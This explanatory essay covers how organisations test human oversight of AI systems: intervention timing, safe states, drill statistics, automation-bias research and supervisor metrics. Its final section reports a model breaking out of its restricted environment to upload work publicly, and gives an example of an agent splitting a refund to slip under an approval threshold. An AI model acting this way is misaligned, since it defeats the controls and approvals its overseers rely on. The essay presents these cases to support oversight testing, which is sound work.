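An organisation can test whether it can intervene in time by planting a fault and measuring how long its staff take to bring the system to a safe state. It first has to define what the system includes, how the system could cause harm, where people can intervene and what counts as a safe state. If it skips these steps, it is likely to test only the switch it already knows about.

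Suppose a town uses an AI system to calculate hardship payments for families. A guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an official checks every amount. In this town, officials confirm only payments above €300. At 18:00 each day, a file with the day's payments goes to the bank, which cannot recall them.

### Drawing the boundary and listing the harms

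If the town tested only the model that calculates the payments, it would leave out the payment file, the alert that warns of a problem and the official who reads the alert. Amin, Dobbe and Renes (2024) argue in *Designing organizational control mechanisms for consequential AI systems* that controlling an AI system in use requires looking beyond the model to the organisation around it. Their method maps the processes that affect how the system works, the people responsible for each process and the feedback between them.

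Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a similarly broad view of alarms that protect chemical plants and oil installations. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensors, the alarm, the operator's response, the equipment the operator works and all the connections between them as one safety function. By that standard, a test of the town's system has to start with the faulty data and end by checking that the payment file was not sent.

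The next step is to list the harms. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard on risk management, requires the provider to consider both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The town's list might include a broken income feed that makes payments too low, a software update that pays some families twice, and a caseworker who enters false incomes to help a relative. For each harm, the town should record the visible sign and estimate the time to harm. The draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels, so two providers could follow it and accept very different delays.

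Even careful engineers can underestimate a hazard. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. The town could likewise overestimate the time to harm, so it should leave a margin and revise its estimate after every near miss.

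### Who holds which control

The inventory lists each control point and who holds it. An adopter that can access the model only through a supplier's interface has a much shorter inventory, as this comparison for the town shows.

| Control point | If the town runs the model itself | If the town uses a supplier's interface |
|---|---|---|
| €300 limit for automatic payments | Town | Town |
| Block on the payment file | Town | Town |
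| Switch to manual calculation | Town | Town |
| Requests to the model | Town can stop new requests and cancel those in progress | Town can stop new requests; cancelling others depends on the interface |
| Model version | Town can return to any version it has kept | Town can choose only among versions the supplier still offers |
| Retraining or repair of the model | Town | Supplier |
| Detailed logs of the model's operation | Town | Supplier decides what the town can see |
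| Shutdown of the model itself | Town | Supplier |

When the town uses a model through a supplier's interface, it still controls what happens to the model's outputs but loses most of its control over how the model produces them. It can still stop a wrong payment. But if the model starts to misread incomes, the town cannot repair it, and may not know that the supplier has changed something. The supplier could also disrupt the town's service by withdrawing a model version or suspending the town's account.

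An organisation needs to do more than name someone for each control point. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene: authority (including access permissions), skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the task. The town can easily check access by having every official on the list, including the deputies, log on and reach the control. It needs a realistic drill to learn whether they would be willing to use the control.

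The inventory should also state what each control depends on. If the block on the payment file runs on the same server as the model, one crash can disable both. Sakharov describes a safety system for the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that can bring equipment into a safe state without relying on the routine controls.

### Choosing a safe state

Stopping all payments would not be safe, because families would go without money. A better choice is to pay each family last month's amount and send new applications to staff. The town has to define the command that puts the system into this state and the signal that confirms the switch. It should also limit how long the system stays in this state, because the amounts become less suitable as incomes change.

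Moving a system to the safe state can also cause harm. Sakharov argues that safety in a large facility depends on both the configurations and the path between them. If an official switches the town's system over halfway through a batch, some families may receive both the old amount and the new one. ISO/IEC use the term "atomic operation" for an operation that the system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. To check whether the switch is atomic, a tester can trigger it in the middle of a batch and count the families who were paid twice or missed a payment.

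### Do the times add up?

EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes real-time oversight as the "critical window" in which an operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene. The window is long enough if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to reach the safe state < time to harm

The time to intervene is measured from when the fault occurs, which may be long before anyone sees an alarm. The condition must hold separately for each harm on the list, because a broken income feed and a false entry by a caseworker may take very different amounts of time to notice.

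The car-safety standard ISO 26262 uses a similar condition. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) explains the standard's "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time from a fault to a possible failure if no safety mechanism steps in. The system must detect the fault and react to it before this interval ends. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) instead describes the interval as the time it takes to detect the fault, respond and restore a safe state. Confusing these two quantities can be dangerous, because an organisation that knows only how long its response takes cannot tell whether the response is fast enough.

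Every 15 minutes, the town's monitoring program compares payments with last month's, so it can take up to 15 minutes to detect a fault. An official may need 20 minutes to read the alert and decide, and two minutes to log on and give the command. The system then needs eight minutes to finish its batch and block the file. The total is 45 minutes, and the file leaves at 18:00. This is fast enough for a fault that starts at 15:00, but if one starts after 17:15, the wrong payments may reach the bank before anyone can stop them. An average over the whole day would hide this problem, because most faults start hours before the file leaves.

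The time to decide is probably the hardest of these to predict. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring "time-to-review-and-patch", which is how long staff take to review and fix a problem that an AI monitor has flagged. AI agents can keep acting during this time, and it can lengthen when many alerts arrive at once. A large fault may itself cause such a surge, so the town should time its officials on a day when they already have a queue of alerts.

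The town can shorten this time by letting officials stop the system first and investigate afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that people can intervene before they have a complete explanation. An earlier alarm would help too. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises setting alarm levels so that operators have time to finish their response before conditions escalate. A more sensitive alarm usually produces more false alarms, which also take up the officials' attention.

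### When no person is fast enough

If the response would take longer than the time to harm, the organisation can try to lengthen the time to harm. The town could stop calculating at 18:00 as before but send the file at 19:00. It would then have at least an hour after any fault, 15 minutes more than its 45-minute response needs. Capping the number of payments in each file would limit the damage but would not delay the first wrong payment. The town could also require approval for every payment, though it would then need enough staff to read what they approve.

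A program could also block the file automatically whenever the day's total differs from the usual amount by more than 10%. An official would set the limit in advance and review each block afterwards. This would catch a broken income feed within seconds, but not a caseworker who adds €50 to a relative's payment. The town therefore has to test the program with each fault on its list, and with files from ordinary days to see how often it blocks a correct one.

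Some harms happen too fast to prevent by stopping the system. If the system emails a family's medical details to the wrong address, the harm may be complete as soon as the email is sent. The town would have to deny the system access to such details or not let it send emails.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to cover this problem. The edition sold by Germany's standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes the headings "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" in its contents list. Only that list is free, so one has to infer what the clauses require. The provider will probably have to work out how much time is available in each risk scenario, and justify a different measure if no person can act within it. The standard is unlikely to give times in minutes, because it is not specific to any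 sector, according to the scope in the British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

### Four ways to intervene

People can intervene in several ways, and a test of one does not cover the others. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give designers too little guidance, and proposes a classification of interventions. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 names four intervention functions in its headings: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. It covers all four in about two pages, so providers will probably have to work out much of the detail themselves. The public enquiry ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and the text may still change. The meanings and measurements suggested here are inferred from the headings and from Article 14 of the AI Act,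 which uses almost the same words.

Disregarding an output means deciding without using it. A tester could give officials some wrong amounts and measure how often they can complete the case from the family's documents alone. The tester should also check where an amount goes after an official ignores it, because if the housing office's computer reads it, the town is still using it.

Overriding an output means replacing it before it takes effect. The town would measure how long the new amount takes to appear in the payment file, and the share of overrides still in place when the file is sent. An override that shows on the screen can be undone an hour later when the system recalculates all payments.

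Reversing an output means undoing it after it has taken effect, which is often only partly possible. If the town underpaid a family by €100, it can send the money the next day, but it cannot undo a missed rent payment. A test would measure how many effects staff can undo and how long this takes. It should also check other offices' records for copies of the wrong amount, because stopping the source does not correct those copies.

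To test the safe state transition, the town would measure the time from the command to a confirmed safe state, and the share of attempts that succeed within the limit. It should run the test under heavy load, in the middle of a batch and with part of the network down. An unconfirmed stop should count as a failure, since the official would not know whether to try something else.

The draft's headings also distinguish retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meaning, retrospective review happens after the output has taken effect, so it can only help to reverse any harm. A provider that relies on it would need strong evidence that the harm can be reversed.

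### Verification and validation

ISO/IEC divide the testing of controllability into verification and validation. CEN-CENELEC define verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. Here, that means checking that the controls meet their specification. Validation, in the usual engineering sense, means checking whether the controls do what their users need in practice.

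Within verification, ISO/IEC distinguish functional from non-functional testing. The town's functional tests would check that the block stops the file and that the display then shows "blocked". They would also put the system into each of its defined states and compare the display with what the system is doing. Non-functional tests would measure the block's speed, its reliability under load, and its resistance to unauthorised use.

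A control can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification allows eight minutes to block the file, and the block always takes seven. If the alert is so vague that officials spend an hour working out what it means, the block is of little use. To validate the control, the town would plant a fault in a normal day's work for its own officials and see whether they notice it in time to stop the wrong payments.

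ISO/IEC also list "retrospective validation", which presumably means checking the controls against experience from real use. The town needs good records for this. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person took. If these records included times, they would show which real interventions came too late. ISO/IEC's companion document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends the technical specification to human control and monitoring, and was still a draft in November 2025.

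Checks based directly on the AI Act can be much less demanding. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into activities for assessors. They divide these into "controls", which examine processes and documents, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. They assign seven checks to Article 14 and classify all seven as controls:

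- a human operator can take control at any time during operation;
- operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary;
- the organisation has defined and documented its oversight of AI;
- users receive clear information and can give or withhold consent;
- users can adapt the system to their preferences;
- users can turn AI functions on or off;
- tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions.

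Only the first two directly concern an overseer's ability to intervene, and none includes a time limit. An assessor could confirm just by reading the manual that an operator can take control. Buscemi and colleagues do include controlled fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures, and a check that a human can take over after a failure, but they place both under Article 15, on robustness. They present their list as a reusable, non-exhaustive reference, so an assessor is free to combine the two articles by injecting a fault and timing the operator's takeover.

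Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical studies in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist is cheap but may show only that a stop button exists. An empirical study can show whether people detect errors and intervene correctly, but it requires expertise and money, and the results may not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests using empirical tests when a checklist leaves the result unclear. The effort involved is a weak argument against testing whether a system can be stopped, because a team can time a stop in an afternoon, far less time than it takes to study how officials judge hundreds of cases.

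### How much a drill proves

Suppose the town runs sixty drills and its staff reach the safe state in time in all of them. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For sixty drills, this gives 4.9%. If the true failure rate were any higher, sixty successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. The town can therefore claim that its staff fail in at most about one attempt in twenty, but not that they never fail.

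Stronger claims require many more drills. It takes 29 drills without a failure to support a failure rate below 10%, and 299 to support one below 1%. A single failure in sixty drills raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 7.7%, and the town would need about 95 drills in total, with only that one failure, to bring the limit back to 4.9%. It must count a late stop as a failure, and it must not discard a bad drill because someone was not ready.

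The same calculation applies to the slowest time measured, but not to the average. After sixty drills, the town can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will take no longer than the slowest one in the drills.

These figures apply only to conditions like those in the drills. If ten of the sixty drills took place at night, the upper limit for the night-time failure rate is 26%, because it is based on only ten results. If the same experienced official took part every time, the drills show little about how her colleagues would perform. Staff are also likely to react faster when they know that a drill is coming.

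Under HSE's industrial safety guidance, an alarm function that relies on an operator counts as a safety instrumented system if it fails less than one in ten times it is needed. A dedicated standard covers such systems. Sixty successful drills would put the town's stop below that failure rate, if real emergencies resembled the drills. The guidance does not specify how reliable an assessor should assume an operator to be.

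*Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector on the website Human Factors 101, is more cautious, and one of its overriding principles is that the safety of major hazards must not depend on a human response to an alarm. An organisation following this principle would add an automatic barrier wherever a failure could be catastrophic, however well its drills went. If two barriers each fail one time in 20 and their failures are unrelated, both would fail only one time in 400. If the automatic block and the official's alert rely on the same monitoring program, they can fail together, and the second barrier adds much less protection.

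### What stopping costs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists effort, economic cost, delay and the harm that a mistaken intervention could do among the factors that determine whether stopping a system is feasible. AESIA recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, alongside a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system supports.

The town can test this plan by staying in the safe state for longer than a few minutes. Suppose 400 new applications arrive each day and staff can process 120 by hand. The backlog grows by 280 a day and reaches 1,400 after five days. A drill that ends as soon as the screen shows "blocked" would not reveal this backlog or any problems with restarting, such as the system processing applications that staff have already decided.

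Other services may depend on the system. If a school gives free meals to children whose families receive aid, its software may treat a missing aid decision as a refusal. The town should list everyone who uses the system's outputs, and try stopping the system in a test environment with their systems connected. If a service cannot handle missing data, the safe state should supply the last valid decision, marked with its date.

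Comparing costs also helps decide how certain an official must be before she stops the system. If a stop costs C and prevents harm of H when the alarm is genuine, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is genuine is greater than C/H. With a cost of €2,000 and a harm of €40,000, the threshold is 5%. She should then stop the system even if nine out of ten such alarms are false, but she is unlikely to do so if her manager treats each false alarm as her mistake. The comparison works less well for harms that have no price, such as a family going without food, and the town may want to set a lower threshold for these in advance.

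### When to test again

A drill is evidence about the system, staff and workload on the day it took place. Langer and colleagues note that it is still unclear how often organisations should repeat oversight tests, and whether system updates or staff changes should trigger them. AESIA advises particular care whenever an organisation starts using a new version of the model or its data.

After each change, the organisation can check which part of the timing condition is affected and retest only that part. New staff affect how long it takes to decide and act. A new model may produce faults that the monitoring program does not recognise, so the town should plant faults again and measure detection. If the bank starts to pay out within seconds, the time to harm may shrink even though nothing in the town has changed, and a response that was fast enough may now be too slow.

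The town needs suitable records to notice such changes. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate headings for events that may indicate a substantial modification and events that help adopters monitor the system. An adopter that uses a supplier's interface may see no record of a change to the model. It can send the same test cases to the model every day and investigate when the answers change, but it will detect only changes that affect those cases.

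Controls can also fail when nobody has changed the system, for example because a password has expired. If a control breaks unnoticed λ times a year on average, and the town tests it every T years and repairs it at once, the control will be out of order about λT/2 of the time, as long as λT is small. A control that breaks once in five years will be unavailable about 10% of the time with yearly tests, and less than 1% of the time with monthly ones. A short monthly check that the switch still works may therefore protect the town better than a large yearly exercise, although only the exercise tests whether people know when to use it.

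## Will the people in charge notice when they need to intervene?

People who supervise AI systems often miss errors, even when they are experts who know that the system can be wrong. A stop button that works within seconds doesn't help if they don't notice that they need to press it. An organisation therefore needs evidence about whether its supervisors notice errors, as well as whether its controls work.

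Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The tool marks suspicious areas, gives a probability of bleeding and moves urgent cases up the queue. A radiologist reads each scan and signs the report. She can overrule the tool with one click, but she might not do so in the right cases.

### Why experts follow wrong advice

The best-known cause is automation bias, which can lead to errors of omission and commission. The radiologist makes an error of omission if she misses a bleed because she was relying on the tool to warn her and it didn't. She makes an error of commission if the tool marks a harmless calcification as a bleed and she reports a bleed despite what she can see.

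Experience weakens the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists were falsely told was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drop may be smaller in practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often.

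Mistakes in AI suggestions also have a large effect on people trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got suggestions without errors, while some of the other group's suggestions contained serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

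Warning people about a specific flaw in an AI system may not stop them from following its advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Users of the generic AI followed its advice just as readily as others followed the fair AI's, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 calls for, may likewise achieve little.

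However, these professionals may have had reasons for following the AI. Their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose performed, and in later interviews participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A bank's loan officers may have similar incentives. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

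Small details of a task also affect how many AI errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bank could see the same effect if it makes staff justify each override in writing but not each approval. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the best performers made no clear difference.

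### When attention, skill or authority runs out

*Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Organisations often respond by adding alerts, but frequent false alerts can lead people to dismiss genuine ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose the hospital installs a program that warns the radiologist when the scanning tool may be wrong. The tool errs on 20 of 1,000 scans. The program catches 18 of these errors but also gives false warnings on 5% of the other 980 scans, or 49 scans. Only about one warning in four is genuine, so after a few weeks the radiologist may dismiss the genuine warnings as quickly as the false ones.

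Relying on a tool can also erode the skill people need to check it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* attributes this to reduced practice, missing feedback and the habit of leaving mental work to the machine. A radiologist who trained before the tool arrived may recognise a subtle bleed that a younger colleague has rarely had to find unaided. The hospital could have both read a sample of old scans without the tool every few months, and track their accuracy over the years.

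Other supervisors notice the problem but lack the power to act. A hospital might hold a radiologist responsible for every report she signs while allowing her only ninety seconds per scan. If the AI tool misses a bleed, investigators could find her signature on the report and look no further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. An assessor should therefore ask who sets the pace of work and what happened to the last person who slowed it down.

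### Do people and AI do better together?

Supervision can also do harm when people overrule an AI that was right. To find the net effect, researchers have to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that made this comparison. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

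When people outperformed the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

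Generative AI has not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone and the researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small.

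These averages don't show whether supervision makes a system safer, because they don't give extra weight to the worst errors. A hospital may accept several needless second opinions to catch one missed bleed. But the averages contradict the assumption that adding a person can only help. As AI tools outperform their supervisors at more tasks, harmful overrides will probably become a larger part of the problem.

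People and AI worked well together in a cardiology trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). For each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one general cardiologist assessed the records with help from AMIE, an experimental system from Google, and another assessed them without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it.

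The assisted cardiologists also caught some of AMIE's mistakes. In 6.5% of cases, they reported that it had probably made up something clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging reports, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The cardiologists could look at the original test data and question the system, which many supervisors cannot do. O'Sullivan and colleagues counted only the mistakes the cardiologists noticed, so nobody knows how many they missed.

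### Does the law ask too much of supervisors?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and others require that people keep discretion over the final decision. Seven call for "meaningful" human input.

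An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone who approves everything. But giving people real discretion can make decisions worse. Green cites studies of American judges who often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

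"Meaningful" oversight is supposed to prevent both mistakes by ensuring that supervisors understand the algorithm and do not depend on it. But in several of the studies that Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

Green also thinks such policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and moves the blame from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm to front-line staff with little power. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it.

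The main reply is that supervisors fail because organisations design their task badly. Green mentions an exception to his own argument. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens families.

Newer experiments support this reply. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two cues meant to help physicians decide when to trust ChatGPT. The trial gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light combining ratings from three different language models. This group scored significantly higher. However, the traffic light is also advice from a machine, and it could stay green if all three models made the same mistake.

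*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested an "evaluative" assistant for people who report illegal online content and must identify the legal provision it breaks. Evaluative assistants generally present evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one. This one substantially improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. It helped less when the AI's suggestion was completely off-topic, probably because people already handled those cases better.

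Green's argument is therefore strong against a law that merely requires a person to be present, but weaker against oversight that an organisation has carefully designed and tested. There is better evidence for redesigning the task than for training alone. Green's proposal allows oversight if agencies can prove that it works. His criticism also covers only people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, and a hospital can have other staff who look for patterns across thousands of scans.

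### Who should be watching what

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues propose a framework that includes these other staff. It separates the *task layer* (the work, the AI system, its users and the rules they follow) from the *oversight layer* (the people who monitor that work for risks, with their own tools and rules). A radiologist can belong to both layers, as a user when she reads a scan with the AI system's help and as an overseer when she corrects the system.

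Oversight takes place at three levels. At the real-time level, people correct individual outputs before these cause harm. At the systemic level, they look for trends and may have the system retrained or redesigned. At the compliance level, they enforce laws and contracts. The framework comes with a template in which an organisation describes the goals, tools, people and procedures at each level. This is a condensed version of the template for head scans:

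| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | The radiologist writing the report | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | Marked areas and confidence scores on one patient's scan | Changes in alert rates, clusters of errors and shifts in reporting times | Compliance reports, reports of harm and negligence claims |
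| What they can do | Ignore or override the output, and alert other doctors | Restrict or suspend the tool, or require retraining | Restrict use, impose sanctions or withdraw certification |
| How they can fail | Automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure | Combined figures hide important errors, or everyone leaves the problem to someone else | Rules lag behind practice or are too general |

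Suppose the tool misses more bleeds on images from one old scanner. Each radiologist corrects a few of these errors a year and sees no pattern. A senior colleague could see the pattern, but only if she receives the corrections in a form she can sort by scanner. The hospital has to describe this reporting channel in the template, and may discover in doing so that it doesn't have one.

Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring example, it showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. These trials tested whether the template was practical and useful, but not whether using it prevents harm.

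The framework has three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. *Handover* means people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. *Error detection* means people recognise inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* means people correct wrong outputs and trust right ones well enough that people and AI together outperform either alone.

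Each grade needs its own test. The hospital could test handover by switching the tool off during a shift and checking that radiologists still read urgent scans in time. To test error detection, it would have to plant errors. To test synergy, it would have to compare the person alone, the AI alone and both together, as Vaccaro and colleagues did. Since most combinations do not achieve synergy, an organisation should not claim it without this comparison.

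### How to measure supervisors

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. The most direct test is to plant errors. The hospital can take old scans with a known diagnosis, change the tool's output on some of them and mix all the old scans into the radiologist's normal list. A colleague who knows which scans are part of the test keeps the resulting reports out of patients' files.

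The hospital then calculates the *hit rate*, which is the share of wrong outputs that the radiologist rejects, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The hospital needs both because she could get a perfect hit rate by rejecting everything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

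The hit rate depends heavily on which errors the testers plant. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for emissions data. A hospital that planted only obvious errors would make its radiologists look better at catching errors than they are. Hospitals should plant the kinds of error that their tools make in practice, and report a hit rate for each kind.

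Tests also tend to contain far more errors than real work does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that planted errors can overstate detection, citing visual search research in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. To keep errors rare, the hospital could plant one in only every 200 scans, but a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would then need 120 working days to encounter 30 planted errors. If she caught 24, her measured hit rate would be 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Pooling several radiologists' results gives a more precise average but can hide the weakest radiologist's performance.

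A radiologist may miss an error because she trusts the tool too much or because she could not have made the diagnosis herself. The hospital can tell which by asking for her diagnosis before showing her the tool's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public, used this method. It counted a case as automation bias if someone first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its wrong answer. The method detects only errors of commission, so the hospital would need a separate test for bleeds that the tool fails to mark.

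*Time per case* is easy to record but hard to interpret. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones. The measure is most useful for exposing checks that cannot have taken place. A radiologist who signs the report after ten seconds has not checked a scan that takes a minute to scroll through.

The *override rate*, the share of all outputs that a supervisor rejects, is also easy to record and can be very misleading. In the table below, each radiologist checks 1,000 scans for bleeding. Anna and Ben use the same tool, and Carla uses a better one. Anna and Carla check carefully, while Ben rejects one output in ten at random. Because each scan either shows bleeding or does not, rejecting a correct output produces a wrong report.

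| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the tool | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| **Override rate** | **10%** | **10%** | **1%** |
| Hit rate | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Wrong reports after checking | 20 | 180 | 2 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Anna removes most of the tool's errors and Ben nearly doubles them. Carla overrides least and has the fewest wrong reports. Yet her work would look suspect under some of the guidance that Green examined, which treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

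The hospital can calculate when checking does more good than harm. If the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and the radiologist has a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, she corrects more errors than she adds when

e × H > (1 − e) × F

A radiologist with the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts (H = 0.44 and F = 0.10) would remove more errors than she adds only if the tool is wrong in more than about 19% of cases. If it is wrong in only 2%, she would add more errors than she removes. Her checks would still be worthwhile if each error she caught would have done more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

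## What must be assessed differently when the system acts on its own?

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out with tools such as email, databases and payment services. Human control is harder to assess for an agent than for a system that only scores or advises. An agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reviews the first, and it may carry on after someone tells it to stop. The controls that could stop it often belong to several companies.

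Suppose an online clothing shop uses an agent to handle returns. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and books couriers. At busy times it issues ten refunds a minute, averaging €60 each. An employee needs two minutes to check a refund, so the shop would need 20 people to check them all, which would leave it little reason to use the agent.

### From single outputs to chains of actions

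*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the use of outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a plain language model. Agents also change things in the world without asking for approval at each step, and may try another way if the first fails.

This persistence can make old test results misleading, because a barrier's success against an earlier model is weak evidence that it will stop a newer one. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then uploaded its work to a public website, whereas earlier models had given up.

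OpenAI also argues that checking actions one at a time is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. Suppose the shop's agent needs an employee's approval for any refund above €100, and a customer demands €450. If the agent sends five refunds of €90, each one passes the check, so a tester has to look at everything the agent did for that customer.

For an ordinary system, an assessor compares the time to intervene with the time to harm. If an agent does a little harm with each action, the assessor also needs to know how much harm builds up before it stops:

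total harm = harmful actions per minute × average harm per action × minutes from fault to safe state

If a fault makes every refund wrong, the shop loses €600 a minute. It loses €350 if the agent stops after 35 seconds, and €18,000 if it stops after half an hour. The shop should decide before the test how large a loss it can accept.

### Who holds the controls

The shop bought its agent from a software company, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. A payment company sends the refunds and a courier firm collects the parcels. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects and sets separate duties for each, and that the model's developer, the agent's provider and the adopter may be different organisations.

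The model's developer and the shop can each stop only part of the process. The developer can cut off access to the model but cannot tell which refunds are wrong. The shop can withdraw the agent's access to the payment service, but the agent may keep telling customers that their money is on its way.

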